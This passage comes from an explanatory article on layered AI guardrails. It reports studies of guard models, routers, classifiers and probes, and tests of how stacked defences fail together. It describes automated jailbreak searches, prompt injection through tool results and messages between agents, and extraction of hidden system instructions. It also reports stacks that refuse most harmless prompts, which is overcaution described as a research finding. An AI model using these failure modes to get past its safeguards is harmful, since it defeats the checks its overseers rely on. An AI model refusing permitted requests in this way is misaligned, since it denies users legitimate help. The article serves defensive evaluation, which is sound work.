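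The actual check blocked seven of the 47 answers (15%). It reviewed 36 and released 29 of them, so most of the answers to harmful prompts that got through had been reviewed. One possible reason for the releases is that Jev received each answer without the prompt. Some of the released answers may also have been harmless. One of the researchers read 40 of the unprotected model's answers to harmful prompts and found that six were safe.

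The output check also blocked six answers to harmless prompts, including one about choking an opponent in judo. Without it, the setup would have refused four harmless prompts instead of ten. The drop from 27 false refusals to 10 therefore came entirely from raising the blocking threshold from 0.5 to 0.9.

A plain input filter with a better threshold would have worked just as well. Set to block at 0.765, it refused 4% of harmless prompts, as selective review did, and answered 4.6% of harmful ones, compared with 5.6% for selective review. Adjusting all three thresholds of the selective setup lowered the share of harmful prompts it answered to 3.9%, but the researchers chose those thresholds on the same prompts they used for the comparison. In a separate trial, they chose thresholds on 60% of the prompts and tested them on the rest, and the best selective setting had no middle range, so it reviewed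 nothing.

### Sending each conversation to a specialist

An earlier check can also choose which guard model runs next. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (Mo, Wen and colleagues, 2026) proposes this as a remedy for what it calls task interference, where training a guard model to judge one kind of risk can make it worse at judging another. For example, an agent that deletes someone's e-mails without permission has done something unsafe, even if no sentence in the conversation is offensive. A single guard model has to learn this standard together with different ones for hate speech, self-harm and cyberattacks.

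Their system, RouteGuard, has five small specialists, which cover agent misconduct, cyber and information risks, physical harm, non-violent wrongdoing and social risks such as hate speech. A router reads the conversation first and picks one or more of them, or none if the conversation seems harmless. If R(x) is the set of specialists it picks for conversation x, and Eᵢ(x) is the set of violations that specialist i finds, the result is

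V(x) = ⋃ Eᵢ(x), taken over every i in R(x).

If V(x) is empty, the system returns "safe".

Suppose the imaginary shop's assistant refunds money to a stranger's account without permission, and the router picks only the social-risk specialist. Mo and colleagues train each specialist to return nothing when a violation falls in another specialist's field, so this one correctly returns nothing, V(x) is empty, and the verdict is "safe". The agent specialist might well have caught the refund, but it never ran. The verdict alone doesn't reveal the mistake, because a harmless conversation gets the same one.

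Routing errors are somewhat less risky in conversations with several violations. If the router picks even one of the right specialists, the system can still return "unsafe" with an incomplete list of violations.

To test RouteGuard, Mo and colleagues built GuardZoo, a collection of 32,460 conversations from nine existing datasets. About half are unsafe, with violations in 15 categories. Three language models labelled every conversation, and human annotators decided the 12,327 cases where the models disagreed. The researchers held back two of the nine sources, containing 6,663 conversations, to test each system on unfamiliar material. They trained on 80% of the rest and tested on the other 20%, about 5,200 conversations.

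The table gives the share of safe-or-unsafe verdicts that were correct and the category F1, averaged over the categories. F1 combines missed violations and false alarms into one score, where 100 is perfect.

| System | Familiar sources: correct verdicts | Familiar sources: category F1 | Unfamiliar sources: correct verdicts | Unfamiliar sources: category F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One guard model (Qwen3Guard-8B) | 89.0% | 70.5 | 81.5% | 19.2 |
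| One guard model (LlamaGuard3-8B) | 88.2% | 68.8 | 84.8% | 28.9 |
| RouteGuard with its largest router | 89.2% | 71.0 | 87.1% | 30.4 |
| Same specialists, graph-based router | 80.1% | 58.7 | 83.9% | 23.8 |
| Same specialists, nearest-neighbour router | 71.3% | 48.6 | 79.5% | 17.0 |

RouteGuard barely beat the best single guard model on familiar sources. Its advantage was clearer on unfamiliar sources, though every system did badly at naming the categories there.

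The last three rows show how much the specialists depend on the router. All three use the same specialists, but the share of correct verdicts on familiar sources drops by 18 percentage points with the weakest router. Testing the specialists alone would not reveal this. Mo and colleagues don't report the routers' errors separately, so some of the drop may come from specialists raising false alarms on harmless conversations that a router sent them.

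The evidence for task interference is mixed. Among models with 0.6 billion parameters, the agent specialist scored 94.4 in its own field, compared with 80.6 for a single guard model. The physical-harm specialist also led, 78.6 to 73.1. But the single model did slightly better on non-violent wrongdoing, and larger single models beat the specialists on social risks.

Mo and colleagues also tried five guard models that each covered every category. With a small router, these generalists were competitive, and one version slightly beat the specialists on category F1. With a larger router, the specialists did better. This may be because any generalist might recognise a violation even when the router chooses badly, whereas choosing the wrong specialist can rule out detection.

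Running all five specialists on every conversation would prevent misrouting. Together they have 3 billion parameters, fewer than the 4-billion-parameter router that Mo and colleagues also tested, so running them all need not take more compute than routing with that model. But it would cause more false alarms, as happens whenever any single check can veto.

Even a perfect router can't choose correctly if no specialist covers a threat. The paper's list of specialist fields includes only 14 of the 15 categories, leaving out terrorism and organised crime. This may be a slip in the list rather than a real gap in coverage.

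Some products use a classifier to choose where a request goes and a separate guardrail to decide later whether it should have been routed at all. *Influence of Prompt Engineering on Small Language Models for Guarded Query Routing* (2026) warns that errors compound when the two disagree. In its tests of 22 models that make both decisions at once, small models often rejected unsuitable requests correctly but failed to assign valid ones to the right field. A developer who tested only the rejections would therefore overestimate how well these models route requests.

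### Extra text in front of the guard model

Retrieved documents can change a verdict even when the right guard model runs on every message. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* tested five guard models on 6,795 harmful requests, with and without five Wikipedia passages, and used 54,179 answers from eight language models for the output test. About a tenth of verdicts changed on average, but the share varied by guard model, from 3% to 24% for input verdicts and from 5% to 15% for output verdicts.

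Of the input verdicts that changed, 72% had been correct before. For output verdicts the figure was 64%, based on 150 changes the researchers labelled by hand. A single passage caused many of the changes, and adding more made little difference. Irrelevant passages also changed verdicts, and two of the five guard models changed their input verdicts more often with random passages than with relevant ones.

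Retrieval changed about 14% of input verdicts on harmless requests, but only a third of those changes were for the worse. The researchers suspect that harmless encyclopaedia text makes the guardrail more likely to return a "safe" verdict. This corrects false refusals but also makes the guardrail miss harmful content, so a tester who measured only false refusals would conclude that retrieval improves it.

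The same shift in scores could do more damage in a stack with selective review. If added documents lowered a harmful prompt's score from 0.4 to 0.2, the prompt would fall out of the middle range and the answer would go out without review. The Jev study didn't use retrieved documents, so how often this would happen is unknown.

An output filter's stability also depended on which model had written the answer, and no model's answers were easy for every filter to judge consistently. Llama Guard 2 and Llama Guard 4 changed their verdicts least often on answers from Gemma-7B-it, a small Google model, but GPT-oss-20B changed its verdicts most often on those answers. If the shop replaced its main model to get friendlier replies, its output filter could become less reliable even though the filter itself hadn't changed.

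The researchers tried two remedies. Instructions to ignore the documents reduced the number of changed verdicts for three of the five input filters and all five output filters. But with four of the input filters, a larger share of the remaining changes was for the worse. More reasoning lowered GPT-oss-120B's rate of changed verdicts by only about 0.5 percentage points on inputs and 1.5 on outputs. GPT-oss-20B used up its token allowance while reasoning and gave no verdict in about 20% of cases. In a live product, the fail-open or fail-closed setting would determine the outcome in those cases.

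A developer can avoid the problem by giving the guard model only the user's message and the answer, without the documents. But the documents may contain hostile instructions, so they need a separate check.

### One classifier for both sides of the conversation

A guard model can also have too little context. Some answers look harmless without the question, so an output filter that receives only the answer can't detect the problem. Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers had this weakness. Anthropic trains these guard models on artificial examples generated from written rules about allowed and forbidden content, in this case content related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. One classifier read the prompt and another read only the response, so both could miss an exchange whose meaning depended on the two together, without either classifier interfering with the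 other.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the earlier pair of classifiers with an exchange classifier. It checks the prompt first, then keeps checking the response together with the prompt as the model writes. The first version ran a fairly large guard model on all text and cost 50% more than the pair. To save money, the researchers put a smaller exchange classifier in front, which passed only about 10% of traffic to the larger one.

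The final version is cheaper still because its first stage is a linear probe, a weighted sum of numbers that the main model computes anyway while it processes text. If the probe's score is high enough, a guard model based on Claude Haiku 4.5 also scores the exchange, and the system combines the two:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

Claude Code's second stage can lift a block by itself, but here the first score still counts in the final decision.

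The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage and decides the rest alone, so a harmful exchange with a low probe score never reaches the guard model. Selective review in the Jev study has the same gap, but Jev decides whether to skip an answer based only on the prompt. The probe keeps scoring as the answer appears, so it still checks a harmful answer that follows a harmless-looking prompt.

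The table compares the four designs. A serious vulnerability is an attack that got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| Design | Computing cost (old pair = 100) | Production traffic refused | Serious vulnerabilities found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
| One exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 attempts |
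| Small exchange classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 attempts |
| Probe, then probe and guard model together | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 attempts |

The comparison between the first two designs is the most relevant to choosing between separate filters and one combined classifier, but it is based on few vulnerabilities. At the old pair's rate, testers would find about four serious vulnerabilities in 226,000 attempts on average, and would find two or fewer by chance roughly one time in five. The three exchange designs together had eight in 993,000 attempts, less than half the old rate. That difference is harder to attribute to chance, but the later designs also used newer models, so reading both sides may not explain the whole improvement.

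The vulnerability counts also depend on who did the testing. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that expert testers outside the reward programme did find attacks on the two-stage design without a probe. These attacks worked across the forbidden questions, but finding them took substantial effort and automated tools.

The 0.05% refusal rate in Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* comes from a trial on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025. The paper counts every refused query, including any that deserved refusal, so the rate of false refusals can't be higher than this. Anthropic calls this an 87% drop from the original system, which had a reported rate of 0.38%. Compared with the newer paper's 0.073% for separate classifiers, the drop is about a third. The final design refused slightly more queries than the single exchange classifier but used about one fortieth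 of the compute. According to Anthropic, it would add roughly 1% to the compute needed to run Claude Opus 4, while the original classifiers added 23.7%.

### Judging the answer by the question

A guard model that reads both the prompt and the answer may learn to ignore one of them. In *HaloGuard 2.0*, Lenin, Sangameswaran and S (2026) tested their company's guard model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one safe and one unsafe. The first version judged both answers correctly in 13.9% of pairs, while random guessing would have scored 25%. It did worse than chance because it tended to base its verdict on the prompt and so give both answers the same verdict.

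The guard learned this shortcut from its training data. Of 144,721 unsafe answers, only 3,122 (2.2%) began with any harmless text. Nearly all the others were harmful from the first word, so the guard could do well in training by deciding from the prompt before any answer appeared.

To correct this, the researchers added 106,043 answers in which safe and unsafe replies to the same prompt had similar wording and length. About half the unsafe ones began harmlessly. They then averaged the original model with a copy trained on the new data. The guard's average F1 on six public tests rose from 72.8 to 83.6, and its false alarms fell from 1,465 to 912. These gains may be somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose what kinds of answers to add based on the guard's errors on the same six tests.

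Even a test with matched pairs can mislead. An earlier attempt raised the share of correct pairs to 88% but improved F1 on the public tests by only 0.16 points. The safe and unsafe answers in that attempt came from different language models, and the researchers think the guard had partly learned to recognise the models' writing styles.

Other guard models have a similar problem. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) measures "prompt leakage", in which the prompt influences a verdict that should concern the response. Leakage changed the verdict in about 30% of cases for WildGuard and several other guard models, and in 6% for the paper's new model. Guard models with separate instructions for judging prompts and responses largely avoided it. The exchange classifier's advantage therefore depends on using the prompt to interpret the response without letting the prompt decide the verdict.

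*Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) shows how much a guard loses by relying on the prompt. When the researchers hid the response from classifiers trained on both prompts and responses, only 46% to 49% of the exchanges the classifiers blocked were unsafe. The test is a little unfair, because the classifiers always had a response to read in training. But an output guard that judges mainly by the prompt has much the same problem, and it largely repeats the work of the input filter. It will tend to block safe answers to alarming questions and miss harmful answers to innocent ones, which are the cases an output guard is meant to catch.

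## Do more layers protect more? Stacks measured in parts and as a whole

The usual argument for stacking guardrails assumes that they don't repeat one another's work. It has three steps:

1. Each layer stops some harmful requests.
2. The layers miss different requests.
3. Their miss rates therefore multiply, and several mediocre layers make one strong stack.

According to Alotaibi and Ahmed, security researchers routinely recommend layering, but nobody had measured the second step of the argument for any pair of guardrails. Most researchers inferred it from the guardrails' different ways of working. The argument also leaves out interactions between guardrails.

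### What a second filter adds

Suppose two filters read the same text. Filter 1 misses a share p₁ of harmful requests and filter 2 misses a share p₂. The share that both miss is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)),

where ρ is the correlation between their misses. The first term is the product from step 3, and the second corrects it for misses that coincide more or less often than chance would predict. If the misses are independent, ρ is 0. If the filters miss exactly the same requests, ρ is 1.

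With p₁ = p₂ = 0.1, the square root equals 0.09, so the share of harmful requests that both filters miss is 0.01 + 0.09ρ. That is 1% if the filters are independent and 5.5% if ρ = 0.5, more than five times as much. The second filter is still useful, because the first would miss 10% by itself. The imaginary shop's two fraud filters, which shared eight of their ten misses, have a correlation of about 0.78. Filters with ρ of about −0.11 would do better than independent ones, because they would never miss the same request.

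A low correlation between two filters' misses doesn't always mean that the filters complement each other. If one misses 3% of requests and the other 72%, at most 3% can get past both, which limits the correlation (ρ) to about 0.11. At that value, every request that gets past the strict filter also gets past the lax one, so the lax filter adds nothing, even though 0.11 looks close to independence.

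### Seven guardrails tested alone

Alotaibi and Ahmed put seven guardrails around Vicuna-7B, a small open model from 2023 that gives harmful answers fairly easily. They chose it so that enough attacks would succeed to show whether two guardrails fail together. They repeated the study with Llama-2-7B-chat, another 2023 model that refuses far more often.

The harmful requests were 100 examples from JailbreakBench, a public test collection. For each one, an automated search that took account of how the guardrail works looked for a prompt that would get past it and produce a harmful answer. Alotaibi and Ahmed ran this search three times, for a total of 300 attempts per guardrail. They also ran a second automated search, which used a different method and tried about one thirtieth as many prompts.

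The table gives the attack success rate on Vicuna for each guardrail alone. The last column shows how many of JailbreakBench's 100 harmless prompts got no answer.

| Guardrail | How it works | First search | Second search | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | The model answers or refuses by itself | 74% | 22% | 8% |
| Likelihood filter | Blocks text that the model finds very improbable | 72% | 24% | 8% |
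| Anomaly filter | Blocks odd-looking text without using a model | 74% | 24% | 8% |
| Middle-layer probe | Looks for signs of harm in the model's internal activity | 73% | 21% | 26% |
| Early-layer probe | Does the same at an earlier stage of processing | 75% | 21% | 15% |
| Guard model | Classifies prompts and responses | 3% | 19% | 26% |
| Priming prompt | Adds an instruction that makes the model more likely to refuse | 75% | 7% | 39% |
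| Voting step | Has the model answer four slightly garbled copies of the prompt and follows the majority | 65% | 19% | 20% |

The first step of the argument for stacking fails here, because five of the seven guardrails made no detectable difference against the first search. They may still work against other attacks. The likelihood filter blocked none of the 100 prompts it received from the first search, but all 100 from another class of attack.

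The second search changed the ranking. The guard model, by far the best layer against the first search, let 19% of attacks succeed, compared with 22% with no guardrail. The priming prompt had achieved nothing against the first search, but it cut the second search's success rate to 7%. The comparison is imperfect because each search adapted to the guardrail it faced. Even so, it suggests a better reason for layering than multiplied miss rates. A company doesn't know which kind of attack it will face, and different layers may work against different attacks. Alotaibi and Ahmed didn't test the guard model and the priming prompt together.

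### When the grader refuses to grade

Alotaibi and Ahmed used a language model to judge which responses were harmful. It refused to give a verdict on 240 of 8,003 responses, most of which came from attacks that had worked. Counting these responses as harmless would have understated attack success by 7 to 9 percentage points for most of the guardrails. A malware scanner makes the same mistake if it treats a refusal as a clean result.

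A second grader, from a different developer, judged all 240 responses and found 167 harmful. One researcher then read 618 responses without knowing the graders' verdicts. These were 197 that the first grader had declined to judge, 341 on which its verdicts had differed over five attempts, and 80 chosen at random from the rest. The researcher agreed with the second grader on 77% of the declined cases. Where the first grader's verdicts had differed, the researcher agreed with its majority verdict no more often than chance.

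The researcher found 494 harmful responses in this sample, and the graders found 402, so the published success rates may be somewhat too low. Errors of this size can't explain the drop from 74% to 3% with the guard model, but they could affect the differences of a few percentage points between the other guardrails.

### Do the layers miss the same requests?

One way to compare two guardrails is to attack each separately and record which of the 100 harmful requests succeed. For the 15 pairs that didn't include the guard model, the correlation between the two guardrails' results ranged from 0.49 to 0.65, which looks like evidence of shared weaknesses.

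But repeated attacks on the bare model also tend to succeed on the same requests. Alotaibi and Ahmed's three attacks on the undefended Vicuna had an average correlation of 0.62 with one another. Only five of the 15 guardrail pairs exceeded this average, by at most 0.026, which keeps them within the 0.56 to 0.66 range of the three comparisons behind it. The study therefore provides no evidence that any two guardrails share a weakness separate from the model's.

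Their failures are still correlated, partly because some requests are more likely than others to be answered whichever guardrail is in place. When the researchers adjusted for how often the model answered each request without a guardrail, the average correlation for these pairs fell from 0.59 to 0.17. Choosing guardrails with very different designs doesn't remove this common source of failure.

The guard model's correlations with the other layers were much lower, at 0.11 or less. For the guard model and the likelihood filter, though, 0.11 is about the highest value possible given their miss rates of 3% and 72%. Nearly all of the few requests that got past the guard model also got past the likelihood filter.

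Separate attacks use different prompts, whereas all the guardrails in a real stack must handle the same one. Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore collected 800 prompts from their searches and ran each one through every guardrail. The guard model blocked 786, the middle-layer probe 30, the anomaly filter 7, and the likelihood filter and early-layer probe none. The last two had a correlation of 1 only because neither blocked anything. Without a test of the bare model on the same prompts, that correlation would have looked like a serious shared weakness.

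With Llama-2, the number of blocked prompts was misleading in a different way. The middle-layer probe blocked 514 of 800 prompts, but Llama-2 would have refused nearly all of those anyway. The anomaly filter blocked only 295, many of which would otherwise have succeeded.

### Attacking the assembled stack

Alotaibi and Ahmed then attacked the guardrails as a stack under a veto rule. The likelihood filter ran first, followed by the anomaly filter, the two probes, the guard model, the priming prompt and the voting step. They predicted that a request would succeed only if it had succeeded against every guardrail in the separate attacks. This is the same product of single verdicts that defines an interaction effect.

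With all seven layers, 2.3% of attacks succeeded, compared with 3% with the guard model alone. Both rates are too low for a useful comparison, so the researchers also tested the stack without the guard model and four pairs of layers.

| Stack | Predicted from the parts | Measured | Best single layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven layers | 2% | 2% | 3% |
| Six layers, without the guard model | 47% | 57% | 65% |
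| Likelihood filter and anomaly filter | 65% | 72% | 72% |
| Both probes | 67% | 75% | 73% |
| Middle-layer probe and priming prompt | 67% | 76% | 73% |
| Anomaly filter and voting step | 59% | 66% | 65% |

Multiplying the six separate success rates, as step 3 of the argument suggests, would have predicted 14%. That is far too low, partly because each rate already reflects the model's own refusals, so multiplying the rates counts those refusals six times. The more careful prediction of 47% was also too low.

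Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gaps between predicted and measured rates to interactions among the layers, but chance in the searches could produce gaps of the same size. A request that stays blocked in one search may get through in the next. The prediction for a pair counts a request as blocked if it stayed blocked in either of two searches, while each test of the assembled pair uses only one search.

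The formula for two filters shows how much this matters. Two attacks on the bare model each succeed on 74% of requests, with a correlation of 0.62, so both succeed on

0.74² + 0.62 × 0.74 × 0.26 = 67%.

If a developer mistook these two attacks for tests of two different guardrails, the predicted rate for the pair would be 67% and the measured rate would be 74%, a gap of 7 percentage points due entirely to luck. The gaps for the four real pairs were 7 to 9 points. Luck has an even larger effect with six searches. By a rough calculation, six attacks on the bare model would all succeed on only about half of the requests, which could easily account for the ten-point gap in the six-layer stack. A developer still shouldn't rely on such predictions, but the gaps don't show that the layers interfered with one another.

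Comparing a stack with its best single layer avoids most of this problem. None of the four pairs did better than its stronger member. But three of the pairs combined two guardrails that had made no detectable difference alone, and the fourth added one of these to the voting step. The results are therefore little evidence about pairs in which both layers work.

Attacks succeeded 57% of the time against the six-layer stack and 65% of the time against its best single layer, though the 95% confidence intervals overlap. On Llama-2, the stack did no better than the priming prompt alone, as attacks succeeded 6.3% of the time against the stack and 5.3% against the prompt.

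### Harmless prompts that only the stack refused

The results for harmless prompts are stronger evidence of an interaction effect, because they don't depend on a search that can succeed or fail by chance. When the seven guardrails were tested one at a time, at least one of them refused 60 of the 100 harmless prompts. The assembled stack refused 83, including 23 that no guardrail had refused alone. The result was the same in all three repetitions.

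Alotaibi and Ahmed trace the extra refusals to the priming prompt and the voting step. The priming prompt changes the model's instructions and the voting step changes the text it answers, so neither simply allows or blocks a request. Suppose a user asks how to kill a frozen program. With only the priming prompt, the model is cautious but still treats this as a computer question. With only the voting step, the garbled copies are clear enough for the model to answer most of them. With both, the already cautious model receives garbled sentences containing the word "kill" and refuses three of the four copies, so the user gets a refusal.

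This explanation is plausible, but the study didn't test these two layers as a pair on harmless prompts. Alotaibi and Ahmed also suggest that the probes read internal activity that the other layers have altered. That is hard to reconcile with their description of the stack, where the probes check the original prompt before those layers run.

Several guardrails refused the same harmless prompts. When any one guardrail can block a prompt, this overlap helps users because fewer prompts are blocked in total. Guardrails refusing independently at the measured rates would have blocked 81 harmless prompts, and the overlap should have reduced that to 60. The assembled stack lost this advantage and blocked slightly more than 81.

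The full stack was hardly safer against the first search than the guard model alone, but it refused 83% of harmless prompts, compared with 26% for the guard model. Most of the added refusals came from the other six layers, which refused 82% on their own.

The stack did even worse on 400 prompts from OR-Bench, a collection of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. It refused 398 of them (99.5%), while the guard model alone refused 35%. With Llama-2, the stack stopped all 300 attacks but also refused all 500 harmless prompts from the two collections.

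These percentages don't show what a current product would do. Both models are small and date from 2023, and Alotaibi and Ahmed tested the stack in only one order. The harmless prompts were also chosen to look risky, so most customers of the imaginary shop would get fewer refusals. Grading errors make small differences in attack success unreliable. The study covers only single messages, not conversations.

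### One filter that stopped every counted leak

A simpler guardrail did much better at protecting a few known secrets. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) put an access token and two other secrets into the hidden instructions of an assistant running on Gemini 2.5 Pro. They switched off Gemini's built-in safety filters and tried to extract the secrets with an automated search that made ten attacks per round and adapted to the replies. Six of the seven researchers work for Swept AI, a security testing company whose product the paper recommends.

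The researchers tested an output filter that blocks any reply containing text from the hidden instructions. They also tested five other defences: an input filter, security rules in the instructions, the same kind of rules repeated at both ends, tags around the user's message, and a priority ranking of instructions. Each of the five failed when used alone, after between 39 and 277 rounds. The output filter recorded no leaks in 15,000 attacks. (The paper describes six runs of 5,000 attacks, which would make 30,000. The lower figure would fit the three runs in which the filter worked alone.)

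The perfect score is less impressive than it sounds because the filter and the scoring program both look for exact text from the instructions. If the assistant revealed a secret in an altered form, the filter could miss it and the scoring program wouldn't count it as a leak. Deep and colleagues acknowledge this gap. They also don't report how many harmless replies the filter blocked.

When Deep and colleagues combined the other five defences without the output filter, 23 of 5,000 attacks caused a leak, and the worst leak scored 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. They conclude that layering reduces the damage from leaks but can't prevent them. Their scoring system supports a more favourable conclusion, because each secret adds 0.30 to the score, so a leak of 0.10 can't contain a complete secret in its original form. It could contain the assistant's name or a few phrases from its instructions.

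The strongest of the five defences leaked secrets after 277 rounds, or about 2,770 attacks. All five together leaked none, at least in exact form, through 5,000 attacks. This suggests that several weak layers can protect more than any one of them. However, the combined stack appears to have been run only once, and a second run might have ended differently, because in these tests the decisive leak came suddenly after long periods with little progress.

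With the output filter in place, the study can't show whether the other layers help, because the filter already stops every leak that the scoring program can detect. The imaginary shop could use such a filter to protect its passwords because it has a complete list of them, but it has no such list of possible insults or fraudulent requests.

### Different defences for different routes

Layers can also each check a different route into a system. In *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, Paul and Nandy (2026) studied a group of six agents that analyses financial documents. An attacker could plant instructions in the user's message, a tool's results or messages between agents, or try to misdirect the agent that coordinates the work. Paul and Nandy tested 14 variants of these attacks, each with 50 texts, on three older models, including GPT-4o. They reported the highest success rate among the three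 models.

They added four defences:

- signatures that show which agent wrote a message;
- a filter on everything that enters or leaves an agent;
- tool permissions that match each agent's role;
- a monitor that looks for unusual patterns of messages.

According to the paper, these defences reduced the overall attack success rate from 31.2% to 4.2%. Paul and Nandy call them "compositional" and say that each covers attacks the others don't.

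Their results for single defences make it possible to test that claim. Suppose each defence removes the same proportion of attacks in the stack as it does alone. For attacks in the user's message, the filter alone reduces success from 19% to 8.4%, the monitor reduces it from 19% to 14%, and the other two defences have no effect. The predicted rate for the stack is

19% × (8.4/19) × (14/19) = 6.2%.

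This method starts from the success rate without the four defences, so it doesn't count the model's own refusals more than once. The same calculation for the other routes gives the predictions below.

| Route of attack | Before the defences | Best single defence | Predicted for the stack | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's message | 19% | 8.4% | 6.2% | 3.8% |
| Tool results | 43% | 9.5% | 6.6% | 4.6% |
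| Messages between agents | 31% | 2.8% | 2.2% | 1.2% |
| Misdirecting the coordinator | 28% | 4.5% | 1.3% | 3.4% |

The stack did better than predicted on three routes, so the defences there seem to complement one another. It did worse than predicted against attempts to misdirect the coordinator. The monitor alone had already reduced their success rate to 4.5%, and adding three more defences lowered it by only 1.1 percentage points. The other defences may mostly stop attempts that the monitor would have caught anyway. The shortfall from the prediction could also be due to chance, since it amounts to only about three of the 150 attempts on this route.

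Some of these figures are doubtful. Weighted by the number of variants on each route, the four measured rates average 3.2%, not 4.2%, although the same weighting does reproduce the starting figure of 31.2%. The paper says the remaining successes came from attacks in user messages and tool results, but its table also shows successes on the other two routes. None of the four measured rates corresponds to a whole number of successes in the 150 or 200 attempts described for each route. They could be averages over repeated runs, though the paper doesn't say so.

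The reported improvement is large even with these inconsistencies. The best single defence, the filter, would still let about 18% of all attacks succeed, because it does nothing against attacks in messages between agents. The signatures nearly eliminate those attacks but do nothing about malicious tool results. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's stack, by contrast, most layers were different ways of detecting the same harmful prompts.

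The attack texts were fixed by the time the four defences faced them, and Paul and Nandy warn that an attacker who adapts could do better. The stack could also disrupt many harmless tasks. The filter has a false positive rate of 2.3%, and a typical task involves 15 messages between agents. If the rate applies to each message and the errors are independent,

1 − 0.977¹⁵ = 29%

of harmless tasks would trigger at least one false alarm. The paper doesn't report how many harmless tasks the full stack interrupts.

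### Better protection at 84% refusals

*Blind, Not Weak* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured both the benefits and the false refusals from adding layers to models that read text and images. A guard model that reads only text can't detect a harmful request inside a picture, so the study added a rewriting step that transcribes the picture and restates the request in plain words for the guard model. An optional second check, called "reguard", also runs the guard model on the request before it is restated.

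They tried 100 harmful requests with 11 attacks each and counted a request as answered if any attack succeeded. This is a more realistic test than the average success rate, because an attacker can try several methods. The average was about a quarter as high. The table shows results for the guard model WildGuard with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small model that reads images.

| Stack | Harmful requests answered | Harmless prompts refused |
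|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 89% | 26% |
| Guard model | 77% | 48% |
| Guard model and rewriting step | 68% | 62% |
| The same, with the second check | 43% | 83% |
| The same, with paraphrasing and voting | 30% | 84% |

The last layer has the model answer several paraphrases of the prompt and take a vote. It worked well with the earlier layers because it failed on different attacks than they did, as the argument for stacking requires. The rewriting step helped the guard model with requests in images, while paraphrasing was better against requests disguised as program code. Adding the last layer caused almost no further false refusals.

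The improvement is still uncertain. Adding the last layer stopped 24 requests that had succeeded without it, but 11 that had failed without it now got a harmful answer. The difference had a p-value of 0.04, not corrected for the study's many other comparisons. Repeated runs without the last layer ranged from 35% to 56%, so chance may explain part of the drop from 43% to 30%. Zhang and colleagues tested this combination with only one guard model and one main model, and they treat it as a direction for further research.

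The refusal rate would make the stack impractical for most products, although these harmless prompts were also chosen because they look dangerous. None of the 30 configurations in the main comparison kept harmful answers at or below 40% while refusing fewer than 70% of harmless prompts.

Adding a layer also made one guard model, Llama Guard 3, less effective. The rewriting step raised the share of harmful requests that succeeded from 66% to 78%. This increase isn't statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but it appeared again on a second set of 100 requests. Llama Guard 3 blocked 94% of harmful requests disguised as code, but only 21% after the rewriting step turned them into ordinary prose. The rewrite removed information that the next guardrail needed, as did the masking step that hid a fraudster's name.

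The second check let Llama Guard 3 read the original code again, and the share of successful requests fell to 49%. With WildGuard and the same layers, the share was 43%, a difference within the study's margin of error. But the stack with WildGuard refused 83% of harmless prompts, compared with 36% for the stack with Llama Guard 3.

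## How to test a stack for interactions

With seven guardrails, a team can build 13,700 stacks, counting every selection and every order. Sending 1,000 prompts through each would take 13.7 million runs, and most of those stacks would never go into a product. It takes less work to start with checks that can be done in an afternoon, fix the faults they find, and only then run experiments with thousands of prompts.

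### Properties that should hold for any request

The easiest tests compare two runs, so nobody has to decide whether a request is harmful. Software engineers call this metamorphic testing. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) defines a metamorphic relation as a property that involves two or more inputs and their outputs. For example, a search for "red shoes under 50 euros" should never return more products than a search for "red shoes". A tester can check this without knowing the right number for either search. When testing a stack, the tester can treat the list of active guardrails as part of the input.

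Under a veto rule, adding a guardrail that can only block should never let more requests through. The tester runs the same requests with and without the new guardrail and looks for any that get an answer only when it is present. Such answers can be legitimate if a block triggers a retry. For example, a new filter for rude language might reject the assistant's first draft and ask for another. If the first draft also contained a stranger's address, a later filter would have blocked it, but the second draft leaves the address out and reaches the customer. The extra answers are a fault, however, if the new check is so slow that the others run out of time and fail open.

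Swapping the order of two guardrails that only block should leave the verdict unchanged, unless one of them stores information from earlier messages. A team can skip this test for rules written in Cedar, the policy language described earlier, because AWS has proved by automated reasoning that the order of the rules never affects the decision.

Masking a text twice should give the same result as masking it once:

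m(m(t)) = m(t).

Masking a text twice should give the same result as masking it once. If it doesn't, the masking step is probably treating its own placeholders as personal data. This matters in a chat, where the same message may be masked again as part of the conversation history. A difference is expected when the step replaces real names with random invented ones, since a second pass will replace the invented names too. The tester can then check that neither version contains a real name.

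An action the rules deny should stay denied in every mode. A tester can try each forbidden action with manual approval, with automatic approval, after a restart and through a second agent. Some companies let an administrator override a denial in an emergency, and Claude Code's add-ons can do so on some computers. The test should list these exceptions so that it still flags any new ones.

Finally, the log should record a verdict for every required check. A stack will skip later checks if it stops at the first block or reviews only doubtful answers. The log should mark those checks "skipped" and give the reason, because an empty entry could also mean that the check crashed.

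Guard models complicate all these tests because their verdicts can vary by chance. Alotaibi and Ahmed reran 700 prompts with settings that should have produced identical responses, but 6.3% differed. The model occasionally rated two words almost equally, and the way the computer grouped the prompts determined which one it chose. A tester should therefore first repeat some requests unchanged, and then count a property as failed only if verdicts change more often than they did in those repeats.

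*From Untestable to Testable* (2026) describes about 560,000 metamorphic tests of three language models and warns that failures are hard to trace. In ordinary software, engineers can trace a failed test to a particular piece of code, but in a language model the cause may lie somewhere in billions of parameters. A stack is a little easier to diagnose if it saves the text each guardrail receives. An engineer can then find the first guardrail whose input or verdict changed, even if nobody can explain why the guard model's verdict changed.

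### Finding contradictions in permission rules

Software can examine written permission rules without sending any requests. AWS offers a tool for Cedar that looks for four problems, which the examples illustrate using the imaginary shop.

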